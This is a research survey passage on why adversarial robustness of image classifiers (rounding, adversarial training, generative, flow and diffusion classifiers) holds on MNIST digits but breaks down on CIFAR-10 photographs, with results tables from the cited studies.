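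Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the median MNIST image had 47 pixels, out of 784, whose rounded values an attacker could flip. To certify a digit, they listed every rounded version of the image that an attacker could produce and checked that the network labelled all of them correctly. At an L-infinity radius of 0.1, this simple method certified 96.4% of the test digits, compared with 94.2% for the best earlier method they knew of.

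The certified share fell to 25% at a radius of 0.2 and to 4.3% at 0.3, mostly because the lists of rounded versions became too long to check. An image with 47 pixels that can round either way has 2⁴⁷ rounded versions, about 140 trillion. At 0.3, Chen and colleagues gave up on 95.7% of the images, so the low figure is weak evidence of how many of them an attacker could get misclassified.

Robustness is much easier to prove on digits without grey pixels. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, applied an existing certification method to the original MNIST digits and to a copy with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Certified accuracy was 62.3% on the originals and 97.0% on the copy. Thresholding the inputs would have done at least as well on the copy without any special training. If a plain network labels 98.5% of the rounded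 digits correctly, thresholding its inputs gives it a certified accuracy of 98.5% on them at every L-infinity radius below 0.5.

### A trained defence that resembles rounding

Mądry and colleagues developed the best-known defence on MNIST at the time, using adversarial training. At each training step, they searched for the change within a set limit that most increased the network's error, then trained the network to label the altered image correctly. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, their network correctly labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% of those altered by their strongest attack.

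Schott and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one that rounds its input and was trained without adversarial examples. The table also includes an ordinary network that doesn't round its input. The last two columns give the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Median L-infinity attack | Accuracy at L-infinity 0.3 | Median L2 attack | Accuracy at L2 1.5 | Median number of changed pixels | Accuracy at 12 changed pixels |
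|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.08 | 0% | 1.1 | 8% | 9 | 19% |
| Rounded input | 98.5% | 0.34 | 64% | 0.9 | 3% | 11 | 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 0.34 | 88% | 1.4 | 35% | 4 | 0% |

Rounding alone raised the median size of a successful L-infinity attack from 0.08 to 0.34, as much as adversarial training did. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the adversarially trained network is much more accurate than the one that uses rounding, but 0.3 was the limit used in its training. Its accuracy drops from 88% at 0.3 to 50% at 0.34, since half the attacks on it succeed by then.

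If the digits were perfectly black and white, the rounded network would have kept its 98.5% accuracy at 0.3. The grey pixels account for the drop to 64%. They probably also explain why rounding made the network slightly less robust in L2 distance. On purely black-and-white digits, an L2 change of 0.9 could flip at most three pixels, but the attack that minimises the number of changed pixels had to change a median of 11. The L2 attacks probably succeeded by flipping many grey pixels, which each needed only a small change.

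Mądry and colleagues' network had arrived at something close to rounding by itself. When they inspected its first layer, they found that only 3 of the 32 filters were active, and that each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel x at a time and computes

max(0, αx − β)

The filter outputs zero until the pixel exceeds β/α, so small changes to dark pixels disappear. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple attack fooled the network on every test image. One likely reason is that the filter is flat only below its threshold, so changes to bright pixels still get through, whereas rounding removes them as well.

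Built-in thresholds worked better in other experiments. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), networks with an added thresholding layer needed far fewer training images to become robust on MNIST in L-infinity distance. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) links this to image statistics: MNIST's pixels are closer to on–off values than CIFAR-10's, and networks need fewer training images to become reasonably robust on MNIST.

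The adversarially trained network's robustness did not extend to other kinds of change. Its accuracy was 35% at an L2 distance of 1.5. With 12 changed pixels, its accuracy was zero, which was worse than the ordinary network's. Its training had changed each pixel by at most 0.3, so no pixel had turned from black to white.

Mądry and colleagues had reported quite good accuracy even at an L2 distance of 4.5, but they tested the network with an attack that follows gradients. A filter that outputs zero for dark pixels also has a gradient of zero there, which probably hid the weakness. In Schott and colleagues' tests, a gradient attack left the network with 88% accuracy at a distance of 1.5, while an attack that uses only the final label reduced it to 37%.

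Adversarial training was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set the L-infinity limit at 8/255, about a tenth of the 0.3 they used for digits. Their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly but only 45.8% under attack. Later networks have improved on this 2017 result.

### Why rounding fails on photographs

The values in a photograph fill the range from 0 to 255, so many lie near any threshold. Suppose the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture are spread evenly and an attacker can change each by up to 8 levels. About 6% of them, or nearly 200, are close enough to the midpoint for the attacker to push them across it. Rounding every value to 0 or 255 turns each of these small changes into a jump of 255 levels, which makes the attack stronger.

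Finer rounding keeps more of the picture but adds thresholds. Eight evenly spaced output levels have seven thresholds between them, and the attacker can move 44% of the values across one. With 32 levels, the thresholds are about 8 apart, so the attacker can move every value to a neighbouring level and rounding offers almost no protection.

Chen and colleagues tested two-level rounding on ordinary networks for five datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains grey pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. The attack limits differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

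| Dataset | L-infinity limit, in levels out of 255 | Accuracy without rounding | Accuracy with rounding | Accuracy under attack without rounding | Accuracy under attack with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26 | 91.2% | 77.2% | 0% | 38.1% |
| GTSRB | 8 | 97.4% | 61.9% | 7.8% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 95.0% | 38.3% | 4.2% | 18.1% |
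| ImageNet | 1 | 94.5% | 50.8% | 27.5% | 24.4% |

Rounding barely lowers accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it removes more than half of the accuracy and gives little protection even against changes of two levels. Retraining the CIFAR-10 network on rounded images raised accuracy to 80.4% without an attack and 46.4% under one, but the attack was still limited to changes of two levels. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a limit of eight levels, rounding to two values lowered accuracy under attack from 45.5% to 34.3%, and finer rounding raised it by less than two points.

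Choosing the output levels to suit each dataset works when pixel values form well-separated clusters, as black and white do in MNIST. Chen and colleagues found no such clusters among the colours of CIFAR-10, so this did not solve the problem there. They estimated that, with a palette of 300 colours, an attacker could produce about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded versions of the median picture.

Photographs differ from digits in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that pixel values make the difference. Ding and colleagues isolated the effect of pixel values by pushing those in CIFAR-10 pictures towards 0 and 1, so that 0.6 became 0.91, for example, while keeping the content recognisable. They then trained a new network adversarially on the altered pictures. Accuracy under attack at a limit of 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 85.4%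 to 80.0%.

The same pattern appeared with clothing. Adversarially trained networks had 65.3% accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST and 86.6% on a version that showed only the outlines of the clothes. The outline images contain less information, and ordinary networks classified them less accurately, but every pixel in them is black or white. Both figures come from attacks, so true robustness may be lower.

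The thresholding argument may not be the whole explanation. Pushing pixel values towards 0 and 1 also moves images of different classes further apart, which should make any classifier more robust. To control for this, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of some versions of MNIST until the average distance between classes was the same in all of them. The robustness score was then 98.5% for black-and-white digits, 94.9% for the originals and 89.6% for heavily blurred ones. So pixel values mattered beyond their effect on this distance, but Ding and colleagues could not fully explain why.

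### Nearest neighbours on raw pixels

Rounding cannot explain the L2 robustness of ABS, because the median successful attack on ABS had an L2 size of 2.3, compared with 0.9 for the network with rounded input. ABS relies on a digit being closer in L2 distance to images of its own class than to images of any other. The nearest-neighbour classifier tests this property directly, because it uses only the distances to the training images.

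*An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) reports that a nearest neighbour classifier is right 96.9% of the time on MNIST. *Image Classfication*, a copy of the notes for a Stanford computer vision course, reports 35.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with L2 distance. Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *CIFAR-10*, obtained 33.9% with a version that can use several neighbours. Random guessing would score 10% on either dataset.

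Nearest-neighbour classification struggles on CIFAR-10 mainly because much of the L2 distance between two photographs comes from differences that have little to do with the label, such as the background or the position of the object. When Abouelnaga and colleagues compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to the 30 that captured the most variation, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose to 41.8%. Their neural networks reached about 93%, so the labels are not unusually hard to recover from the pixels, and CIFAR-10 has almost as many training images to compare with as MNIST.

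MNIST avoids much of this problem because its digits are centred, similar in size and set against a plain black background. *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2019) likewise attributes the success of raw pixels on MNIST to the many pixels that are nearly always black and the small variation within each class. L2 distance is still not ideal for digits. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* cites earlier work that cut the error from 3.09% to 2.3% by also comparing copies shifted by one pixel, and to 0.52% with a more flexible distance.

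These accuracies also limit distance-based certificates. The radius (d − a)/2 is positive only if the nearest image of the correct class is closer than the nearest image of any other class, which is also the condition for a nearest-neighbour classifier to label the image correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the CIFAR-10 training images as prototypes therefore has a certified accuracy of at most about 35%, however small the radius.

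## Why did generative classifiers lose their robustness on photographs?

ABS draws its own reconstructions instead of looking through stored training images, so it could in principle beat the 35% accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification on CIFAR-10. An early version of *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (Schott et al., 2018) reports that ABS reached only 54% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, against 99.0% on MNIST. Its certified accuracy could therefore have been at most 54%. Later generative classifiers labelled photographs much more accurately, yet tiny perturbations still fooled them.

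### Why redrawing suits digits better than cats

The certified radius of ABS depends on two distances: *a*, from the image to the correct class's reconstruction of it, and *d*, from the image to the nearest image any other class's decoder can produce. With an eight-number code, each digit's decoder can produce most ways of writing that digit and little else, so for a typical 3, *a* is small and *d* is much larger.

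A cat can sit anywhere in the frame, in any pose and in front of any background. Eight numbers cannot describe all of this, so every decoder misses most of the detail, which leaves a and d both large and nearly equal. A bigger decoder can capture the detail, but it may then redraw a dog as well as a cat, which brings d down towards a. An Ju's Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, calls this out-of-domain reconstruction, where an overpowered generator can produce images outside its training distribution.

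Missing detail shrinks the certificate even when the detail is irrelevant to the label. For example, an image with a = 2 and d = 4 has a simplified certified radius, (d − a)/2, of 1.0. Suppose the image also had background detail of L2 size 10 that neither decoder can reproduce and that is unrelated to the difference between the two reconstructions. By Pythagoras' theorem, a would become √(2² + 10²) = 10.20 and d would become √(4² + 10²) = 10.77, so this radius would fall to 0.29. The exact radius would stay the same, because neither d² − a² nor the distance between the two reconstructions would change.

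### First attempts on harder images

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, also built generative classifiers from VAEs. For each class they drew ten codes from the encoder instead of searching thousands, which made classification much faster than in ABS. But the two versions they cite were less than 50% accurate on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++, a much deeper generative model that predicts an image value by value, reached 72.4%.

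Li and colleagues fell back on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with only airplanes and frogs, on which their generative classifiers were more than 90% accurate. They attacked the 1,577 test pictures that all their models labelled correctly. At an L-infinity limit of 0.05 (about 13 of 255 levels), a standard gradient attack left the four generative classifiers with 67% to 84% accuracy. At 0.1, a stronger gradient attack left three of them with 14% to 16% and the best with 38%. The discriminative classifiers generally did worse.

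This is only modest evidence about photographs, because the test used just two classes, airplanes and frogs. An attacker has one wrong label to aim for instead of nine, and the two classes are probably easier to tell apart than most pairs, since airplanes usually appear against the sky and frogs on the ground.

Li and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by rejecting images that were improbable under the model. This worked on digits when the changes were large. On images of airplanes and frogs, it missed changes of 0.1, which are easy to see. They suspected that the per-pixel squared error their models used to score reconstructions was a poor fit for natural images.

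To fix this, they trained generative classifiers on the values in an intermediate layer of VGG16, an ordinary discriminative network with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, instead of on pixels. These hybrids had about 90% accuracy on all ten classes and withstood L-infinity attacks much better than VGG16 did alone. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (2024) later reported superior robustness for a generative classifier on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, again without adversarial training. But the ABS certificate does not extend to the hybrids, because they compare network outputs instead of pixels, so the only evidence for their robustness comes from attacks.

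Ju and Wagner extended ABS to harder image sets in 2020 with E-ABS. Ju's thesis describes progress from simple digits to "structured colored images" and identifies out-of-domain reconstructions and the choice of a similarity measure as obstacles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) developed an architecture and training scheme that let generative classifiers work on ImageNet, so size alone was not the barrier.

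The trouble with photographs also limited what researchers could learn about how closely ABS resembles human vision. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan and colleagues generated images on which two classifiers disagreed and asked people what they saw. On MNIST, ABS predicted people's answers better than any other model tested. When ABS disagreed with a discriminative network, the image was almost always recognisable as the digit ABS had chosen. Golan and colleagues had to leave ABS out of the corresponding comparison on CIFAR-10.

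### Why the label barely affects the likelihood

The most detailed study of the failure is by Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. They used flow models, which convert an image into a code through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps lose no information, the likelihood has an exact formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|

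Here z is the code, and the last term measures how much the network stretches or compresses the space around the image. Fetaya and colleagues turned the flow into a classifier by giving each class its own Gaussian cluster of codes. The stretching term is the same for every class, so the label depends only on where the code lies among the ten clusters.

The ABS certificate does not cover flows either, and Fetaya and colleagues did not calculate a certified radius. They tested the broader hope that a classifier that models the whole image will be hard to fool, or will at least recognise altered images as improbable.

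The first difficulty for Fetaya and colleagues was getting the flows to classify photographs accurately. They report each model's likelihood as a file size, in average bits per pixel value. If a model gives an image probability p, a compression program can use the model to store that image in −log₂ p bits, so lower numbers mean a better model of the images.

| Training of the flow model | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per value | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per value |
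|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Extra weight on the label | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Extra weight, with part of the code reserved for the label | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

At 3.53 bits for each of its 3,072 values, a CIFAR-10 picture takes about 10,800 bits. Naming one of ten labels takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The cost of an image and its label together is

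−log₂ p(x, y) = −log₂ p(x) − log₂ p(y|x)

A model that ignores the label and gives each class a probability of 10% has a last term of 3.3 bits, which is 0.03% of the total. Learning the classes therefore barely improves the likelihood. It can also make the likelihood worse, because a confident mistake that gives the true label a probability of one in a million raises the last term to 20 bits.

The argument is weaker for digits. Fetaya and colleagues padded them to 32 × 32 pixels, so at 0.95 bits per value a digit takes about 970 bits. The label's share of those bits is roughly ten times its share for a photograph. Training for likelihood alone gave 96.9% accuracy on digits.

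To reach 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues multiplied the weight of the label term in their flow model's training objective by 3,072, the number of values in an image. The model then needed 0.07 more bits per value to encode each image, or 215 more bits in all, about 65 times the number needed to encode the label. The conflict between likelihood and accuracy was sharper in PixelCNN++. When they trained it for likelihood alone, it needed 3.05 bits per value, fewer than the flow, but its accuracy was 25.5%. Giving the label more weight raised its accuracy to 85.8% and the encoding length to 3.34 bits per value.

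A generative classifier can be accurate even though the label contributes little to the likelihood, because the correct label only needs to lead the others by a few bits. The label's small contribution explains why training for likelihood does little to teach a model the labels, but we need further evidence to explain why a classifier that has learned them anyway is still fragile.

### Attacks on the classifier and the detector

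Fetaya and colleagues paired each flow with a detector that rejects an image if encoding it takes more than 1.4 bits per value for digits or 4 for photographs. The detector accepted every unaltered MNIST test digit but only 78.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs. To succeed, an attack had to produce a wrong label and pass the detector.

The evaluation used two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients to find a small change that flips the label. The boundary attack uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the classifier labels differently from the original, then moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the labels different.

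Fetaya and colleagues also ran a version of each attack adapted to evade the detector. For the boundary attack, they treated "not an image" as an eleventh class and required every step to stay in a chosen wrong class. They started from a real image of that class because the detector would reject random noise, and the attack would fail immediately.

The table gives the results for the flows with extra weight on the label. The L2 limit was 1.5 for MNIST and 33/255 (about 0.13) for CIFAR-10.

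| Dataset | Attack | Adapted to evade the detector? | Fooled the classifier | Fooled the classifier and passed the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | No | 100% | 0% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | Yes | 100% | 17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | No | 82% | 43% |
| MNIST | Boundary | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | No | 97% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | Yes | 99% | 6% |
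| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | No | 100% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The adapted boundary attack failed on every digit but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture, even though the limit on changes to the pictures was less than a tenth of the limit for digits. The largest change allowed on a picture, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about 0.6 levels out of 255. The results were the same for the flows that reserved part of the code for the label.

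Fetaya and colleagues conclude that they could train robust models for MNIST and that this robustness "completely breaks down" on CIFAR-10. Their results support the claim about CIFAR-10 better than the one about MNIST. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the classifier on every digit within a distance of 1.5, at which ABS kept 80% accuracy, so any robustness the flow had came from its detector. The boundary attack that ignored the detector still evaded it on 43% of the digits. Under Goodfellow's rule of counting the worst attack on each image, at most 57% of the digits were therefore safe.

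The adapted attack got stuck on MNIST digits because every image along its path had to be one the detector accepts. The simple version can pass through images the detector would reject, as long as it ends at one the detector accepts. The adapted attack's failure is therefore weak evidence of how many undetected adversarial digits exist.

These results also qualify Li and colleagues' claim that the robustness of generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 was consistent with that on MNIST. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues never tried the boundary attack. Li and colleagues had tried several other attacks that avoid the classifier's own gradients, but these were weaker than the gradient attacks. The results for flows show that a detector can stop nearly every attack of one kind and none of another. Li and colleagues had declined to claim robustness against all possible attacks.

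### Blends of two images

To find out why the path was open on CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes:

x_α = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀

An equal blend of a 3 and a 7 (α = 0.5) shows both digits in grey, overlaid. A good model of digits should assign this image a low likelihood, since nobody writes digits that way. Fetaya and colleagues blended 1,487 pairs of digits, moving from one digit to the other in 100 steps. On average, the likelihood fell steeply between the two digits, as did the probabilities of both classes. The detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of the pairs.

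On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted every blend of all 1,179 pairs. On average, the model assigned the blends slightly higher probability than the real photographs they were made from, and the predicted label changed smoothly from one class to the other. An attacker can therefore gradually blend a photograph of a truck into one of a cat without the detector rejecting any image along the way.

One probable reason for the high likelihood is that blending removes detail. Averaging two unrelated patterns of equal strength halves their variance, so neighbouring pixels become more alike and take fewer bits to describe. Blending black-and-white digits has a different effect because it produces greys that rarely occur in the training data. Fetaya and colleagues cite earlier research that found a related problem, in which generative models sometimes give higher likelihoods to images from another dataset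 than to images like those in their training set.

Because the label accounts for so little of the likelihood, wrong labels are also hard to detect. A model is 99.999% sure of one label out of ten if the image takes 20 fewer bits under that label than under any other. But an average CIFAR-10 picture takes about 1,400 bits less than the threshold of 4 bits per value allows. If the model pairs a picture of a cat with the label "dog", the extra bits are too few to stand out from the ordinary variation between photographs.

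An average digit is also 300 to 400 bits below its threshold, far more than 20. So the small difference in bits between the right and wrong labels can't by itself explain why the adapted attack failed on digits. The blends come closer to explaining this, because they show that improbable images separate the classes on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

The attack needed only a small change at the end, so the boundary between two labels must pass very close to the original photograph. Open paths don't explain why it is so close. The simple boundary attack also fooled the classifier on every CIFAR-10 picture within a distance of 0.13, so the classifier was fragile with or without a detector.

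### Digits on photographic backgrounds

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in both how hard the images are to model and how hard the labels are to predict. Fetaya and colleagues separated these two factors by replacing the black background of MNIST digits with shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The label still depended on the same pixels, but the model now had to model a photograph behind each digit as well. In other versions, they blurred the backgrounds to make them easier to model.

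| Images | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

The flow correctly labelled 98% of the digits on sharp photographs, but blends between these images were still as probable under the model as real images, just as on CIFAR-10. Adding variation unrelated to the label was therefore enough to cause the likelihood failure, even though the classes were easily distinguished digits rather than objects such as cats and trucks.

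Fetaya and colleagues attribute this to how little of a photograph's uncertainty its class label removes. If you know that an image shows a 1, you can predict most of its pixels by averaging the training images of ones. But knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't tell you where the cat is, how it is posed or what is behind it. On their account, robustness depends on how predictable the images within a class are, regardless of their subject or number of pixels.

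The main text reports only blends for these digits, not attacks. The experiment therefore shows that the likelihood stops separating the classes, but not how small a change would fool the classifier. Fooling a model with 98% accuracy might still take fairly large changes, since the strokes of the digits are as distinct as before.

Photographic backgrounds also remove the two advantages of MNIST described earlier. Most pixels are no longer black or white, and two copies of the same digit are far apart in Euclidean distance when their backgrounds differ. For example, if 600 background pixels differ by 0.25 each, the distance is √600 × 0.25 = 6.1, more than twice the size of the median attack on ABS. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether an ABS-style classifier would suffer more from the likelihood or from the distance, but it does show that changing the background can reproduce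 part of the CIFAR-10 failure.

### A near-perfect model that can still be fooled

If the classifiers failed because their generative models neglected labels and assigned high probability to blended images, a better generative model might fix the problem. Later work tested this idea with score-based and diffusion classifiers. Fetaya and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for caution. In their simple example, the model matches the true distribution almost perfectly, but an attacker can still fool it on nearly half the data.

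The example has two equally common classes of points in d dimensions, arranged around a common centre:

- **Class 0** has a tiny share λ₁ of its points spread evenly through an inner ball of radius 1. The rest fill the thin shell from radius 1 to 1 + Δ.
- **Class 1** has an even tinier share λ₂ of its points in the inner ball. The rest fill a distant shell from radius 2 to 3.

The model fits class 1 perfectly. Its only simplification is that it spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ, as if there were no border at radius 1.

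In many dimensions this hardly changes the distribution, because nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface. With d = 300 and Δ = 0.1, the inner ball has 1/1.1³⁰⁰ of the larger one's volume, less than a trillionth. Let λ₁ be one in a million and λ₂ one in a hundred million. The model then leaves out only the one in a million class 0 points that lie in the inner ball. The KL divergence between the model and the true distribution is below 0.00003 in either direction, so an ordinary test of the model would show almost no error.

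Inside the inner ball, however, the model is badly wrong. Class 0 is really 100 times as common there as class 1, so the right answer is class 0 with 99% probability. The model has spread class 0 so thinly that it gives

q(0|x) = 1 / (1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)^d) = 1 / (1 + 10⁻⁸ × 2.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.00004

The model is 99.996% confident in class 1. It correctly labels every class 0 point in the thin shell, but an attacker can flip the label by moving the point inwards by at most 0.1, which doesn't change its true class. Almost half the data lies in that shell.

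A detector that rejects unlikely inputs wouldn't catch this attack, because the move raises the likelihood under the model by a factor of about 26,000. The model assigns class 1 a higher density inside the inner ball than it assigns class 0 anywhere. Fetaya and colleagues prove a more general result. For any limits on the size of the attack, the KL divergence and the uncertainty in the wrong answer, if there are enough dimensions, some distribution and some model within those limits allow an attack on more than a third of the data.

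KL divergence is an average over the data, so a model's mistake in a region that contains almost no data barely increases it. That region can still be a short distance from half the data, and an attacker can deliberately move inputs into it. It is hard to picture such a small region having such a large neighbourhood in two or three dimensions, but this is common in 300 dimensions.

The proof shows that an accurate density model does not always make a robust classifier. It does not show whether photographs have this geometry. Fetaya and colleagues constructed both the data distribution and the model's mistake, and they leave open whether real vulnerability comes from the models or from the data. The example also does not explain the difference between digits and photographs, since a 784-pixel digit has more than enough dimensions for the same construction. It does not address general limits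 that come from dimension.

In this example, a class 0 point at distance 1.04 from the centre is 0.04 from the inner ball, so the model's answer can be certified within a radius of at most 0.04. The low KL divergence does not show this weakness, but the certified radius would measure it exactly.

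## Do diffusion models restore that robustness?

Fetaya and colleagues' flows were mediocre classifiers of photographs and gave high probability to blends of two pictures. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, looked like a way to fix both faults. Two teams turned them into generative classifiers for CIFAR-10. Under attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier had 0% accuracy, while Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) reported 75.67% for theirs in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*.

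### An accurate classifier with no robustness

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a single network on all ten classes, with the label as an extra input. Separate models for each class, as in ABS, trained unstably and overfitted, because each had only a tenth of the images to learn from. The network estimates the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. These estimates define one fixed path from any image to a point z that resembles pure noise. The likelihood is

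log p(x|y) = log p_T(z) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f(x(t), t, y) dt

Here p_T is the density of the noise and f is the velocity along the path. The integral replaces the stretching term in the formula for flows, using many tiny steps instead of a few large ones.

The classifier labelled 95.04% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 84.0% for the best of Fetaya and colleagues' flows and 95.42% for a comparable discriminative network. It also modelled the images better than the flow did, at 3.11 bits per value against 3.53 (lower is better), so high accuracy no longer came at the expense of likelihood.

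Zimmermann and colleagues attacked it by computing gradients through the whole path. One pass took about 90 minutes on a data-centre GPU, so they tested only 216 pictures. The attack fooled the classifier on every picture, both at L-infinity 8/255 and at L2 0.5. If the 216 were a random sample of the test set, the true robust accuracy is below 1.4% with 95% confidence.

For comparison, they list the best adversarially trained network of the time at 82.32% in L-infinity distance and 66.56% in L2. These two numbers are probably swapped. When Chen and colleagues tested networks trained by the same method, the one trained against L-infinity attacks had 63.28% accuracy under those attacks, and the one trained against L2 attacks had 81.05% accuracy under L2 attacks.

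Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the blending test on 500 pairs of pictures. This time the average likelihood dipped between the two originals, as it should. Their classifier therefore lacked the fault that Fetaya and colleagues had found in flows but was still fragile, so the fault can't be the whole cause of the fragility.

Training on noisy images did not help much with ordinary image corruptions either. On images with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, the classifier had 76.24% accuracy and the discriminative network had 74.42%. With the noise corruptions excluded, the classifier had 75.71% and the discriminative network had 80.21%.

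Zimmermann and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that a robust generative classifier needs a small code. ABS describes a digit with eight numbers, whereas the endpoint z has as many numbers as the picture. The classifiers described next count against this hypothesis because they have no small code either.

### Averaging errors over noise

Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier never computes an exact likelihood. It adds Gaussian noise ε to the image, has the network predict that noise given a label y, and records the squared error. It repeats this at many noise levels and averages the results. A suitably weighted average gives the ELBO:

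log p(x|y) ≥ −E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ] + C

Here x_t is the noisy copy at level t, ε_θ is the network's prediction, w_t is the weight of that level and C is a constant. The classifier returns the label with the smallest average error, because the network should clean up a noisy image of a cat more accurately when given the label "cat" than when given "truck".

This classifier had 93.55% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks that could use the classifier's gradients directly, its accuracy was 35.94% at L-infinity 8/255 and 76.95% at L2 0.5.

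The noise probably explains much of the contrast with 0%. Zimmermann and colleagues' path starts at the image, so a perturbation enters the first step at full strength and later steps can amplify it. Their formula also contains derivatives of the network, which can change more abruptly than its outputs. The diffusion classifier instead computes each error from a separate noisy copy of the image. At a noise level of 0.5, the typical noise in a pixel value is 16 times as large as the biggest change the L-infinity limit allows. If the network gives bad outputs at a particular point, few of the noisy copies will land near it. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because the two networks also differed in design and training.

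In their follow-up paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen and colleagues tried several sets of weights w_t. The weights used to train the network gave 94.92% accuracy on unaltered pictures, while those that make the formula a true ELBO gave 44.53%. They attribute the lower accuracy to the mismatch with training. The more accurate classifier therefore ranks labels by a reweighted denoising error that no longer bounds the likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier used a proper likelihood and had no robustness, so the improvement did not come from a more faithful likelihood.

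### Moving the image before classifying it

To raise the 35.94%, Chen and colleagues added a step they call likelihood maximization. Before classifying an image, the system changes it slightly five times to reduce the denoising error. It does this without a label, since the correct one is unknown, and keeps every pixel value within 8/255 of the image it received. The changes are meant to move a perturbed image back to a region that the diffusion model describes well. This step and the classifier together form the robust diffusion classifier.

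| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under attack at L-infinity 8/255 | Under attack at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, exact likelihood | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

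The adversarially trained networks do best on the kind of attack they trained on, while the robust diffusion classifier stays accurate under both kinds without training on any attack. The diffusion classifiers' figures come from 512 test pictures, so sampling error alone is nearly four points either way. Smaller tests on harder images gave similar rankings. On 128 pictures from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the robust diffusion classifier had 53.12% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, at a limit of 4/255, it led by 58.40% to 56.64%, a difference of four or five photographs.

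How much the 75.67% means depends on the attacks. Likelihood maximization follows gradients, so an exact attack needs second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues' main attack runs likelihood maximization normally but leaves it out when calculating how to change the pixels. They could compare this shortcut with exact gradients only for a version that moves the image once instead of five times. Accuracy for that version was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the shortcut, a difference of two images. The match is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the shortcut works as well against five moves, where approximation errors can build up.

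Some of the measured robustness may also come from randomness that misleads the attack. Each move estimates the denoising error at one randomly chosen noise level. When Chen and colleagues put the step in front of an ordinary network, accuracy under attack was 71.68%, but it fell to 2.34% when each move averaged over all noise levels, which makes it much less random. They argue instead that the randomness makes the classifier more robust by smoothing it. The complete robust diffusion classifier depended far less on randomness. In a slower version that processes each label separately, accuracy was 80.07% with random noise levels and 73.24% with averaged ones.

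### An ideal classifier that compares distances

Chen and colleagues also worked out what a perfectly trained diffusion classifier would compute. Given a finite set of labelled images, the network with the lowest possible denoising error leads to the score

f_y(x) = −E[ (α_t/σ_t²) ‖x − Σᵢ sᵢ x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² ]

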